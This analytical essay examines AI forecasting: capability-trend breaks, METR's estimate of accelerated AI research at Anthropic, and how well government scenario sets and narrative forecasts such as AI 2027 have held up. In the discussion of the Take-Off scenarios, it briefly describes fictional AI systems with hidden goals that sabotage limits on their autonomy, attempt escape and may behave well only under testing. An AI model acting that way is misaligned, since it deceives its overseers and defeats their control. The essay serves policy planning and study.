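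In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A line rising 14 points a year from the first reasoning record, 137 in September 2024, reaches about 167 by November 2026. By this rough calculation, Fable 5.2 is 7 points, or half a year, ahead of the trend. Starting from the next record, 143 in December 2024, reduces the lead to about four months. Either lead is tiny by the standards of AI Impacts, and one or two high scores aren't enough to tell a jump from a steeper slope.

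Published scores can also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. Globaia, which republishes the data, warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the OpenAI model a score of 166, while Epoch AI's November figure was 169. A 3-point change equals about eleven weeks of progress, a large part of the lead under discussion. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

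### Anthropic's acceleration

Public scores lag behind the capabilities of models that laboratories have not released. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

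The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4.

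METR treats this as a change in rate, but a jump probably contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change of pace. That reading doesn't fit the unreleased models in METR's chart. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. If so, a scenario writer who extended METR's rate would overestimate future progress, because part of the gain was a one-time jump.

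In a comment posted after METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025, so each company sped up once rather than the whole field speeding up twice. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. METR instead guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The disagreement matters for a take-off scenario because a loop in which AI improves AI gives reason to expect another doubling, while a training method that arrives late does not.

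Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The published scores also cover only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track wider ability.

### A break in loss without a break in capability

The sharpest change in trend in 2026 was in a more basic measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to 13 of those figures. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a speedup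 of four to ten times.

Nine months at the new pace would cut loss by about 0.117. The same cut would have taken more than five years at the old pace, so progress would be about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts would not yet count this break as substantial, but it would if the new pace lasted until late 2027.

The fitted lines show a change in rate, but the cause may have been a one-off. gw (2026) notes in another forum post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. If so, the steep section is a delayed catch-up and the slope should soon ease. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring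 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that curve also seems to have steepened in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies use different test data, so the curves are not directly comparable.

Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own showed a break matching the one in loss. Earlier, capability had risen while loss stayed about the same. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and pretraining loss does not capture it. Three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, which would let loss and capability move separately.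 Until someone tests this, a signpost that reads "if progress accelerates" is useless unless planners name the measure in advance, because in 2026 one respectable measure showed acceleration and another did not.

### When the measuring stick changes

Many scenarios base their dates on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. At that rate, a forecast based on the earlier estimate would be too low by a factor of ten in less than two years.

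METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow seems more robust than its estimate of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while one plausible error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors therefore matter less for forecasts of change than for a policy that takes effect at a fixed number of hours.

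Even a well-measured rate of progress can be misleading if equal steps on the scale are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving system would seem to advance quickly up to 30 minutes and then slow down. Tests are also becoming too easy for the strongest systems. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left the model's upper limit unclear and made it impossible to say whether an apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model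 capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist with the longest record of checking expert forecasts, scored tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics by 284 experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Their accuracy was best about one year ahead and approached chance at three to five years. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in later tournaments, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. More skilled forecasters could therefore predict further ahead, but most of the questions closed within a year or so.

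Some subjects allow much longer forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The researchers deliberately chose subjects that seldom change, so the nearest AI equivalents are the number of firms that can make advanced chips or the time needed to build a power station, not benchmark scores.

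### How forecasters did on AI

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the questions that had come due from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and AI specialists about 25%. One question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025, and superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. The same people were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they did not underestimate all technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, so being accurate in general did little to keep forecasters from being surprised by AI.

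Over a single year, people who follow AI closely did much better. AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked more than 400 people around the end of 2024 to forecast 2025. Their typical forecasts for benchmark scores were close to the results, though some were a little high. But they greatly underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies the survey covered, which reached a combined annual rate of about $30 billion, nearly twice the typical forecast. Respondents chose to take part, so their results are weak evidence of how well officials or the public would have done.

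In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

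Forecasts can miss in this way without a discontinuity. An earlier post, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As the faster-growing company became a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if each company had kept growing at the same rate. Forecasters who extended the combined trend could have avoided part of the error by forecasting each company separately.

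### When to review a scenario's numbers

Each number in an AI scenario needs a review date that depends on what it measures. METR's chart of Anthropic's models shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, roughly double the public index's 14. If a decision can tolerate an error of 7 points, or half a year of progress at the public rate, the gap between the two trends exceeds that limit in just under six months. Epoch AI also chose six months for its main test of forecasting accuracy, as a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and having enough data to check the forecasts. The review intervals below are judgements based on these records.

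| Content of the scenario | Review it after | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score on one benchmark | 3–6 months | A bullish forecast for FrontierMath was 62 points too low within its period |
| Task length or a capability index | 6 months | The estimated doubling time halved between METR's estimates |
| Company revenue | 6–12 months | Typical one-year forecasts were about half the result |
| Who holds power, and what laws say | 1 year, and no reliance after 3–5 | Tetlock's experts approached chance at that distance |
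| Construction times and other slow constraints | Several years | Specialists kept an edge on some slow-moving variables |

A break can happen the day after a scheduled review, so planners should also review the figures as soon as a result falls outside their range, without waiting to learn whether it was a jump or a change in rate. A forecast can still hold up over a long interval between reviews. The public index rose at close to 14 points a year for two years, and Fable 5.2 ended only about half a year ahead of that line. But a similar line drawn in early 2024 would soon have failed. Epoch AI estimated growth of about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 afterwards, so within a year the old trend was 7 points too low, or more than ten months of growth at the old rate.

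Since 2022, forecasts of AI have mostly been too low. The errors were largest for generalists, for forecasts of several years and for revenue. Some forecasts were too high, even before the 2026 acceleration. When GPT-5 appeared, tdko pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that mid-2025 results were behind the path in *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast with specific dates by Kokotajlo's team. Expectations for 2026 were then too low. Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, compared with METR's estimate of about two times for Anthropic.

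These misses also share a cause. Forecasters in 2022 who did not foresee reasoning models were bound to forecast too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, so a dozen low forecasts may reflect little more than one mistake. That is too little evidence to justify adding a fixed correction to every estimate, and such a correction would have made the AI Digest benchmark forecasts worse. It does justify extending the fast end of a range further than the slow end, while keeping a scenario in which progress slows.

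## Scenario sets written for governments

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI 2030 Scenarios* in April 2025 and had to replace it with *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. Both sets have the same end year and use much the same method, so comparing them shows which parts of a scenario last through rapid progress.

### How GO-Science built its first set

GO-Science wrote the first set quickly, to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. More than 70 people from universities, companies and government contributed. The team started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

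Each of the five critical uncertainties became an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, giving 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent. This technique, called morphological analysis, left 13 combinations, and experts voted on them to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The finished stories could fall between the extremes, so GO-Science scored each one from 1 to 5 on every axis.

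The checks remove futures that experts consider internally inconsistent, while the vote removes consistent ones because others seemed more useful to write up. By the end, no scenario in the first set combined very capable AI, tight control and poor safety, which is the combination GO-Science chose in 2026 to represent a take-off. Of the two scenarios with the highest capability score, one had unsafe AI that anyone could use, and the other had AI controlled by a large company, with a safety score of 4 out of 5. One story in the set did raise the theme, since its evaluators suspect that an AI system is deceiving them, but the scores didn't reflect it.

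The full scenario set was already old when it became public in April 2025. The Government Office for Science had released a paper on scenarios to 2030 in October 2023, using research from April to September of that year, and the text of the full report dates from January 2024. The first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent.

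### What survived the rewrite

GO-Science rewrote all the narratives in 2026 and published a list matching each new scenario to the old one it most resembles. The comparison below adds details from the narratives.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | What carried over | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Progress slows, investors pull back and firms struggle to use AI | AI now writes nearly all code; in the old version it struggled with multi-step tasks |
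| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Many suppliers, widespread misuse, and foreign systems that Britain cannot easily regulate | The capability score falls from 3 to 1, because GO-Science now counts this future as a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | A few technology companies dominate and many people lose their jobs | General systems replace remote workers; in the old version, narrow systems, robots and driverless vehicles did much of the damage |
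| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | A very general system that nobody can fully evaluate | The safety score falls from 4 to 1, and the system definitely has hidden goals |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | None; GO-Science merged it into Take-Off | Highly capable, unsafe AI | The surprise breakthrough by open-source developers has gone |
| None | Augmented Growth | | A new and more favourable future, in which AI mostly assists workers |

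GO-Science reviewed its five critical uncertainties and decided that they still covered the main ones, but it made two substantial changes. It separated job losses from the use of AI, which produced a sixth axis, and it moved constraints such as computing power from the access axis to the capability axis.

The second change shows how an axis can fail. In 2023, the "open access" end of the axis also meant less investment per model and lower computing needs. By 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only about three months behind closed ones, yet capital spending by the largest technology firms had more than doubled in two years. Openness no longer went with low cost, so a single axis could not describe both.

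The axes still lasted better than the details, but partly because almost any news about AI concerns capability, access, safety, use or geopolitics. GO-Science was also reviewing its own earlier choice. The definitions of the ends of the axes are a harder test, and they did not last. In 2023, the bottom of the capability axis meant systems that respond to requests under human oversight. In 2026 it means systems that can automate many digital tasks, and GO-Science warns that even a score of 1 implies AI substantially more capable than today's. An official who compared scores across the two sets would think the "Wild West" had more capable AI than "Open Frontier", when the reverse is true.

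The top of the scale also moved, and the extreme case of 2023 had roughly become the middle case within three years. The most capable system in the 2023 set, which its maker calls artificial general intelligence, can work on one task for several days or weeks. In the middle trajectory of the 2026 set, AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. The comparison is rough because the first description measures the machine's working time and the second measures a person's.

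The old scenarios got the order of some developments wrong. The workforce scenario relied on a breakthrough in AI's ability to act in the physical world. In the 2026 set, automation of physical work still lags behind automation of office work, and GO-Science cites Anthropic's estimate that 99% of current adoption is for computer-based tasks. A department that planned retraining around the old scenario might have started with drivers instead of accountants.

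The first set also listed "key turning points in 2025" for each scenario, and these are specific enough to check. GO-Science meant them as routes to different futures, so they could not all come true. The table compares one turning point from each scenario mainly with the evidence in the 2026 report.

| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts supplies of advanced chips, and only big laboratories can afford them | Wrong: the build-out of AI infrastructure intensified |
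| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | Wrong: the leading developers kept building general ones |
| AI "Wild West" | Cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states finds customers abroad | Largely right: China became the leader in open-weight models |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new architecture ends fears that scaling has reached its limit | Half right: reasoning models brought large gains, but from new training methods and a few months early |
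| AI Disappoints | Investors flee, causing a brief financial crisis | Wrong: outside funding for AI companies rose by over 200% in 2025 |

The two turning points that came closest belong to different scenarios, which fits GO-Science's expectation that the real future would mix elements of several. An official who had picked the single most likely scenario in 2023 and watched only for its turning points would have missed at least one of the two.

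### How GO-Science tried to make the second set last

GO-Science says it avoided tracking advances in particular models because such details could soon be out of date. It describes outcomes in 2030, especially which cognitive tasks people will still do better than AI. This should keep the narratives relevant for longer, but it also makes them harder to check before 2030. GO-Science lists no turning points in the 2026 set and leaves officials to identify the signposts themselves. It advises them to ask how they would know which future was arriving and what they would need to measure.

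GO-Science sorts its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off "based on current trends", but the report contains two quite different trends. Its introduction cites METR's finding that the length of software task AI can complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled about every three months. An annex uses METR's older estimate of a doubling roughly every seven months.

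Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of 160 hours requires 3.7 more doublings. AI would reach that length in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. By the start of 2030, AI could do tasks of about eight working months at the slower rate and about 250 working years at the faster one. In the "continued" trajectory, the figure is a month or longer, which AI would pass well before 2030 at either rate.

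GO-Science cautions that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work and that it did not extrapolate from any single benchmark. Both points are reasonable, since departments should not plan around a 250-year task. But officials cannot tell whether progress has moved from the middle trajectory to the fast one unless they know which trend "continued" refers to. A department using the set should write down a measure and a rate before it begins.

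GO-Science also allows its scenarios to turn into one another. Slow Burn, for example, ends with a warning that a slowdown could make institutions more likely to be caught unprepared by a later breakthrough. In Transformation Economy, developers may be about to automate AI research completely, which would lead towards a take-off. GO-Science recommends an exercise in which officials introduce a shock, such as a failed policy, a trend that stops or an unexpected event, and ask which future it makes more likely. This is a sensible way to prepare for sudden change, because a plan then has to work during the shift from one scenario to another as well as within each. However, a set whose scenarios can blend and switch is compatible with nearly anything that happens, so if it still fits events in 2030, that will be weak evidence that it was a good set.

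#### The missing probabilities

GO-Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. Two of the five have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off. An official who treats all five as equally likely therefore gives a slowdown 40% and a take-off 20%, although nobody chose those figures. In the 2023 set, two of the five scenarios had the highest capability score and only one had the lowest. The rewrite moved the implied odds towards slow progress after three years in which forecasts of AI had mostly been too low. The lowest capability level is now higher than it was in 2023, which offsets some of this shift, but an official who only counts scenarios would not notice.

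The report's key findings also include some judgements about likelihood. GO-Science expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI, which makes Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, look less likely. GO-Science could have given probabilities to the three trajectories without claiming to know the odds of any detailed story. Departments are making such judgements anyway. The health department, for example, dropped both slowdown scenarios when it adapted the set.

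#### The missing British response

Neither set includes any new UK government policy, so that officials can test their own ideas against a fixed background. This works for that purpose, but it makes the scenarios odd. In the first report, GO-Science conceded that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. Other governments do act, so in Take-Off the American and Chinese states reorganise their AI industries while the British state takes no new action. The scenarios also leave out the moves and countermoves that might follow a British decision, which a wargame would explore better.

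In 2023 the rule also led GO-Science to leave out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action. GO-Science then showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. It thought the scenarios' design had probably influenced them, though they had voiced more concern than excitement before seeing the scenarios. Augmented Growth is partly meant to correct this imbalance.

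### How "Take-Off" depicts the break

Take-Off is the only scenario in the 2026 set where capability rises sharply above its trend before 2030. Automated AI research sets off rapid rounds of improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This change in rate keeps growing and leads to a change in the rules, because people almost always approve AI recommendations they struggle to understand.

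The story describes the acceleration in about one sentence. GO-Science does not specify how many months it lasts, whether outsiders could see it coming, or what a minister would have known the week before. Almost everything else in the story happens afterwards. In just two years, from the start of 2029 to the end of 2030, unemployment rises above recession levels, half of the displaced workers find other jobs, mass protests break out, and rival blocs enter an arms race as tense as the Cold War. Officials can use the story to ask whether a policy would work in such a world, but not to rehearse the transition to it.

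In the scenario, the US government gets the best systems first. Its Five Eyes intelligence partners, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. GO-Science puts the public's delay at around six months. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, a six-month delay means the best systems can handle tasks nearly twice as long as the public's can. If it doubles every two months, as it might in a take-off, they can handle tasks eight times as long. A British agency that tests models only when the public gets them would then be testing systems far weaker than the best ones.

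The narrator of Take-Off also knows more than the characters do. Readers learn that the leading system has hidden goals, that it acquired them by accident in training, and that it sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. The characters have only a leaked memo about an attempted escape, a few incidents that look isolated, and fixes that seem to succeed. A policy team that reads the scenario first will find it easy to recommend shutting the system down. In the 2023 version, the system had passed its checks, but evaluators could not tell whether it was behaving well only because it recognised the test. That uncertainty is closer to what a real minister would face, and a facilitator could restore it by giving participants only the evidence the characters have.

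The single take-off scenario also combines outcomes that might occur separately, pairing the highest capability score with the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation and the highest for job losses. If a policy fails in Take-Off, officials can't tell whether progress was too fast or the AI was deceiving everyone. A second version with equally fast progress but controllable AI would help them distinguish these causes. Departments could write one, because GO-Science published its three capability trajectories in a separate annex for use without the rest of the story.

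### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations took nearly the opposite approach to dates, setting out its scenarios year by year. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five stories, each with more than one ending. In Plateau, progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. Arms Race follows competition between the United States and China, and Diplomacy follows an international response to a serious AI incident. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement.

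The Centre for Future Generations used a method similar to GO-Science's but started from more variables. It listed 25 parameters and kept nine that seemed relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of one another. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Two of its rules alone reduce these to 336. The team assumed that the United States and China would not enter an AI arms race unless AI had begun to automate AI research, which removes a quarter of the combinations. It also assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of everyone while America's lead over China was under a year, which removes an eighth of the rest. The second rule is almost a matter of logic, but the first is a political judgement, and GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario nearly contradicts it by combining slow AI progress with high tension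 between two blocs.

The two organisations also treated job losses differently. GO-Science gave them their own axis, while the Centre dropped them from its nine parameters because job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Both decisions are reasonable, and they suggest that the choice of axes depends as much on who will use them as on the technology.

More surprisingly, the Centre left a sudden break out of the nine. It defined a "discontinuous take-off" as one developer going from automating half of AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month, but reasoned that this would mostly raise the chance of misaligned AI, which another parameter already covered. But speed matters to a government even if the AI is aligned, because few public bodies can pass a law, hire staff or sign a contract within a month.

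The parameter that the Centre did keep, automated AI research, requires AI to be able to speed up the whole research process at least threefold. This threshold makes it a better signpost than anything in GO-Science's set. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup for Anthropic is the closest available figure, although it measures something narrower.

The Centre also illustrated its scenarios with projected scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024. The best score that year was 0.75, and the Centre expected the test to stop distinguishing between systems before scores reached about 1.7. In the Takeoff scenario, superintelligent systems exceed the highest score thought possible, so anyone relying on the test could no longer use it to compare systems when they most needed to.

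#### What year-by-year dates cost

The Centre's slow scenario, by Özcan and colleagues, was easy to prove wrong because it gave dates. In it, a shortage of good data and a fall in investment cause progress to plateau further by late 2026, but the best public model that November was ahead of its earlier trend. Progress may still slow down later. GO-Science's version places the slowdown after 2028, so nobody can show it to be wrong for some time. The Centre's dates were still useful to readers, who learned within eighteen months that the timing was wrong.

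One of the Centre's 25 parameters, the outcome of the 2024 US presidential election, was settled while the project was still under way. Experts gave structured feedback that November, two months before DeepSeek's release, so the material on DeepSeek in the final drafts did not get the same scrutiny. The Centre also kept people who worked for AI companies out of its expert group, to protect its independence from commercial interests. That is a reasonable precaution, but it deprived the project of useful expertise if company leaders forecast AI better than other experts do, as Todd's scoring suggests.

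### Twenty options meant to work in every future

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* turns the scenarios into advice for Europe. The Centre began with a longlist of more than forty policies from its earlier research. Evaluators rated each one for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and robustness across the five scenarios. They also recorded their confidence in recommending each one and picked their ten favourites. The Centre kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular scenario.

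Six of the twenty are "very urgent". They include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and speeding up permits for data centres. The Takeoff scenario clearly influenced these choices. The Centre argues that Europe could not build the capacity to act during such rapid progress, so it must already have it. This argument applies a test from assumption-based planning, which is whether an action can wait for a warning, and it gives a good reason to start slow projects such as a secure data centre early.

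The ratings are limited evidence of robustness because evaluators gave opinions about each option rather than calculating its regret in each future. The Centre rates its first recommendation, a unified European capital market, as critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Takeoff, important in Diplomacy and valuable in Plateau. The ratings don't weigh these benefits against costs, so it is hard to imagine a sound economic reform that would fail. Half of the twenty options are not specific to AI, and Europeans were already debating several of them. Such policies may be robust because they have little to do with how AI develops. That is a reasonable basis for adopting them, but it means the scenarios contributed less to the recommendations.

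The Centre also rated the options one at a time, although it insists that they form a system and warns that picking only some of them would undermine the whole. Yet it gives the capital-market reform, which it calls a prerequisite for later steps, the lowest rating for political tractability and the highest for difficulty. A more demanding test would remove that reform and check which of the other nineteen options still work. It would also add a future from outside the Centre's set, since the same five scenarios helped both to identify the options and to test them.

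Even so, the list of options is still useful, although progress did not plateau in 2026 as the scenario assumed. Better cyber defence is worthwhile without a plateau. A policy that depended on one, such as waiting for smaller European models to catch up, would look much worse.

### Sets with a narrower starting point

GO-Science wrote its scenarios for every department and expects each to add its own detail. Other organisations have tied theirs more closely to a particular decision. RAND, for example, built its eight futures for artificial general intelligence with assumption-based planning, which suits a government that already has a strategy to test.

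*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop held jointly by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Focusing on a single policy area limits what the scenarios need to cover. Co-hosting with officials also involves people who might use the work from the start, although it can make it harder to include futures that their organisation would rather not discuss.

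### Whether the AI sets make room for sudden change

Scenario writers worried about sudden change long before they turned to AI. *Writing on the Wall* (Van Notten, 2005), a doctoral thesis on scenario development "in times of discontinuity", treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a symbol of a wider feeling that such shocks had become part of life. But after the recession of the late 2000s, many scenario analysts concluded that short-lived events would have little effect on long-term patterns. That reasoning may hold for emissions scenarios that cover a century, but it doesn't suit a four-year scenario about AI, because one training method changed the trend in AI within months.

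The AI sets do better than this, at least in including breaks.

| Set | Sudden breaks in AI capability | Other breaks |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | Open-source developers build powerful agents in the late 2020s; a company launches an apparent artificial general intelligence near 2030 | A chip shortage; a collapse in AI investment |
| GO-Science, 2026 | AI research automates itself and capability takes off by 2029 | A market correction in 2028; a conflict that disrupts supplies of computing power |
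| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | A take-off; a surprise jump in 2027 after a plateau | A major AI incident; an invasion of Taiwan |

The most instructive sudden change in capability comes in one ending of the Centre's Plateau. In Özcan and colleagues' account, progress has stalled and a leading company gambles on one last enormous training run. The run produces a system that can operate reliably for much longer, but policymakers treat it as an isolated success. Four months later another company releases a similar model for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse, and by December 2027 a group of researchers has removed the safeguards. The jump in capability is modest compared with a take-off. The harm arises because governments fail to respond in those few months, and a reader can see exactly where they could have acted.

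GO-Science's first set included a comparable scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which the breakthrough comes from open-source developers whom the large laboratories were not watching. The laboratories catch up within weeks, but that is long enough for serious attacks. GO-Science merged this scenario into Take-Off in 2026, keeping the danger but no longer having it come from an unexpected developer. In Take-Off, all the most advanced systems come from a partnership between leading American companies and their government, and notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. A department that wants to test its plans against an unexpected newcomer should still use the 2023 version, with updated technical details.

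The sets are not independent, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it might seem to officials who consult several. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) drew on Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* and regarded GO-Science's first set as support for its own method. CFG's list of experts includes Kokotajlo, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and a researcher from RAND. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Hamish Hobbs, then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, advised both CFG and GO-Science. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) later wrote for the OECD, covers the same period. Docherty had also contributed to CFG's work.

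A small field will always have overlaps like these, and they help ideas spread, but they also mean that one shared blind spot could affect every scenario set. GO-Science and the Centre both expect a take-off to begin with the automation of AI research, so a government that tested its plans against both sets would have tested them against the same assumption twice. Its next exercise would gain more from people who expect a sudden change in capabilities to begin some other way.

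## Dated narrative forecasts checked against events

GO-Science's 2026 scenarios give readers little to check before 2030. Narrative forecasts give dates for events, and enough of those dates have passed for people to start checking the predictions. The two best-documented examples are *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he later founded, published in April 2025. The first stops in 2026, before any take-off. In the second, AI systems take over their own development during 2027, so its most important predictions can't be checked yet.

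### Writing one period at a time

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* forwards, one year at a time, because most authors begin with an ending and arrange events to reach it. He judged the story against others and knew of none as detailed that was clearly more plausible. He admits that several passages seemed implausible even to him, but he could think of nothing better and had to move on.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* through to an ending, then scrapped the draft and wrote the whole story again. A second pass lets writers correct the early chapters once they know which details the later ones depend on. The team also wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

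A writer who always picks the most likely length for each step will tend to reach the end of the story too soon, because a delay can add far more time than a fast step can save. In an invented example, a story has eight steps, each with a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six months and a 20% chance of taking a year. Three months is the most likely length for every step, so the writer's story takes two years. But the average step takes 5.7 months, so the average total is nearly four years, and the chance that all eight steps take only three months is 1 in 256.

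Kokotajlo's team guarded against this by checking the story's overall pace against a separate forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the take-off had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had later dates. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, meaning there was about a four in five chance of slower progress.

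Most of *AI 2027*'s authors expected events to move more slowly than in their scenario, which makes it harder to grade fairly. But they introduced the scenario as their "best guess", and many readers took the year in the title as a prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that their median forecasts had been somewhat later.

### *What 2026 looks like*, five years on

An outside reader extracted 35 predictions from the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and graded them. Overall, 19 were completely correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong. The completely correct predictions were 7 of 9 for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023, and 7 of 16 for 2024. Accuracy fell for later years, as expected when each chapter builds on the last. There was one clear error each for 2022 and 2023, and five for 2024.

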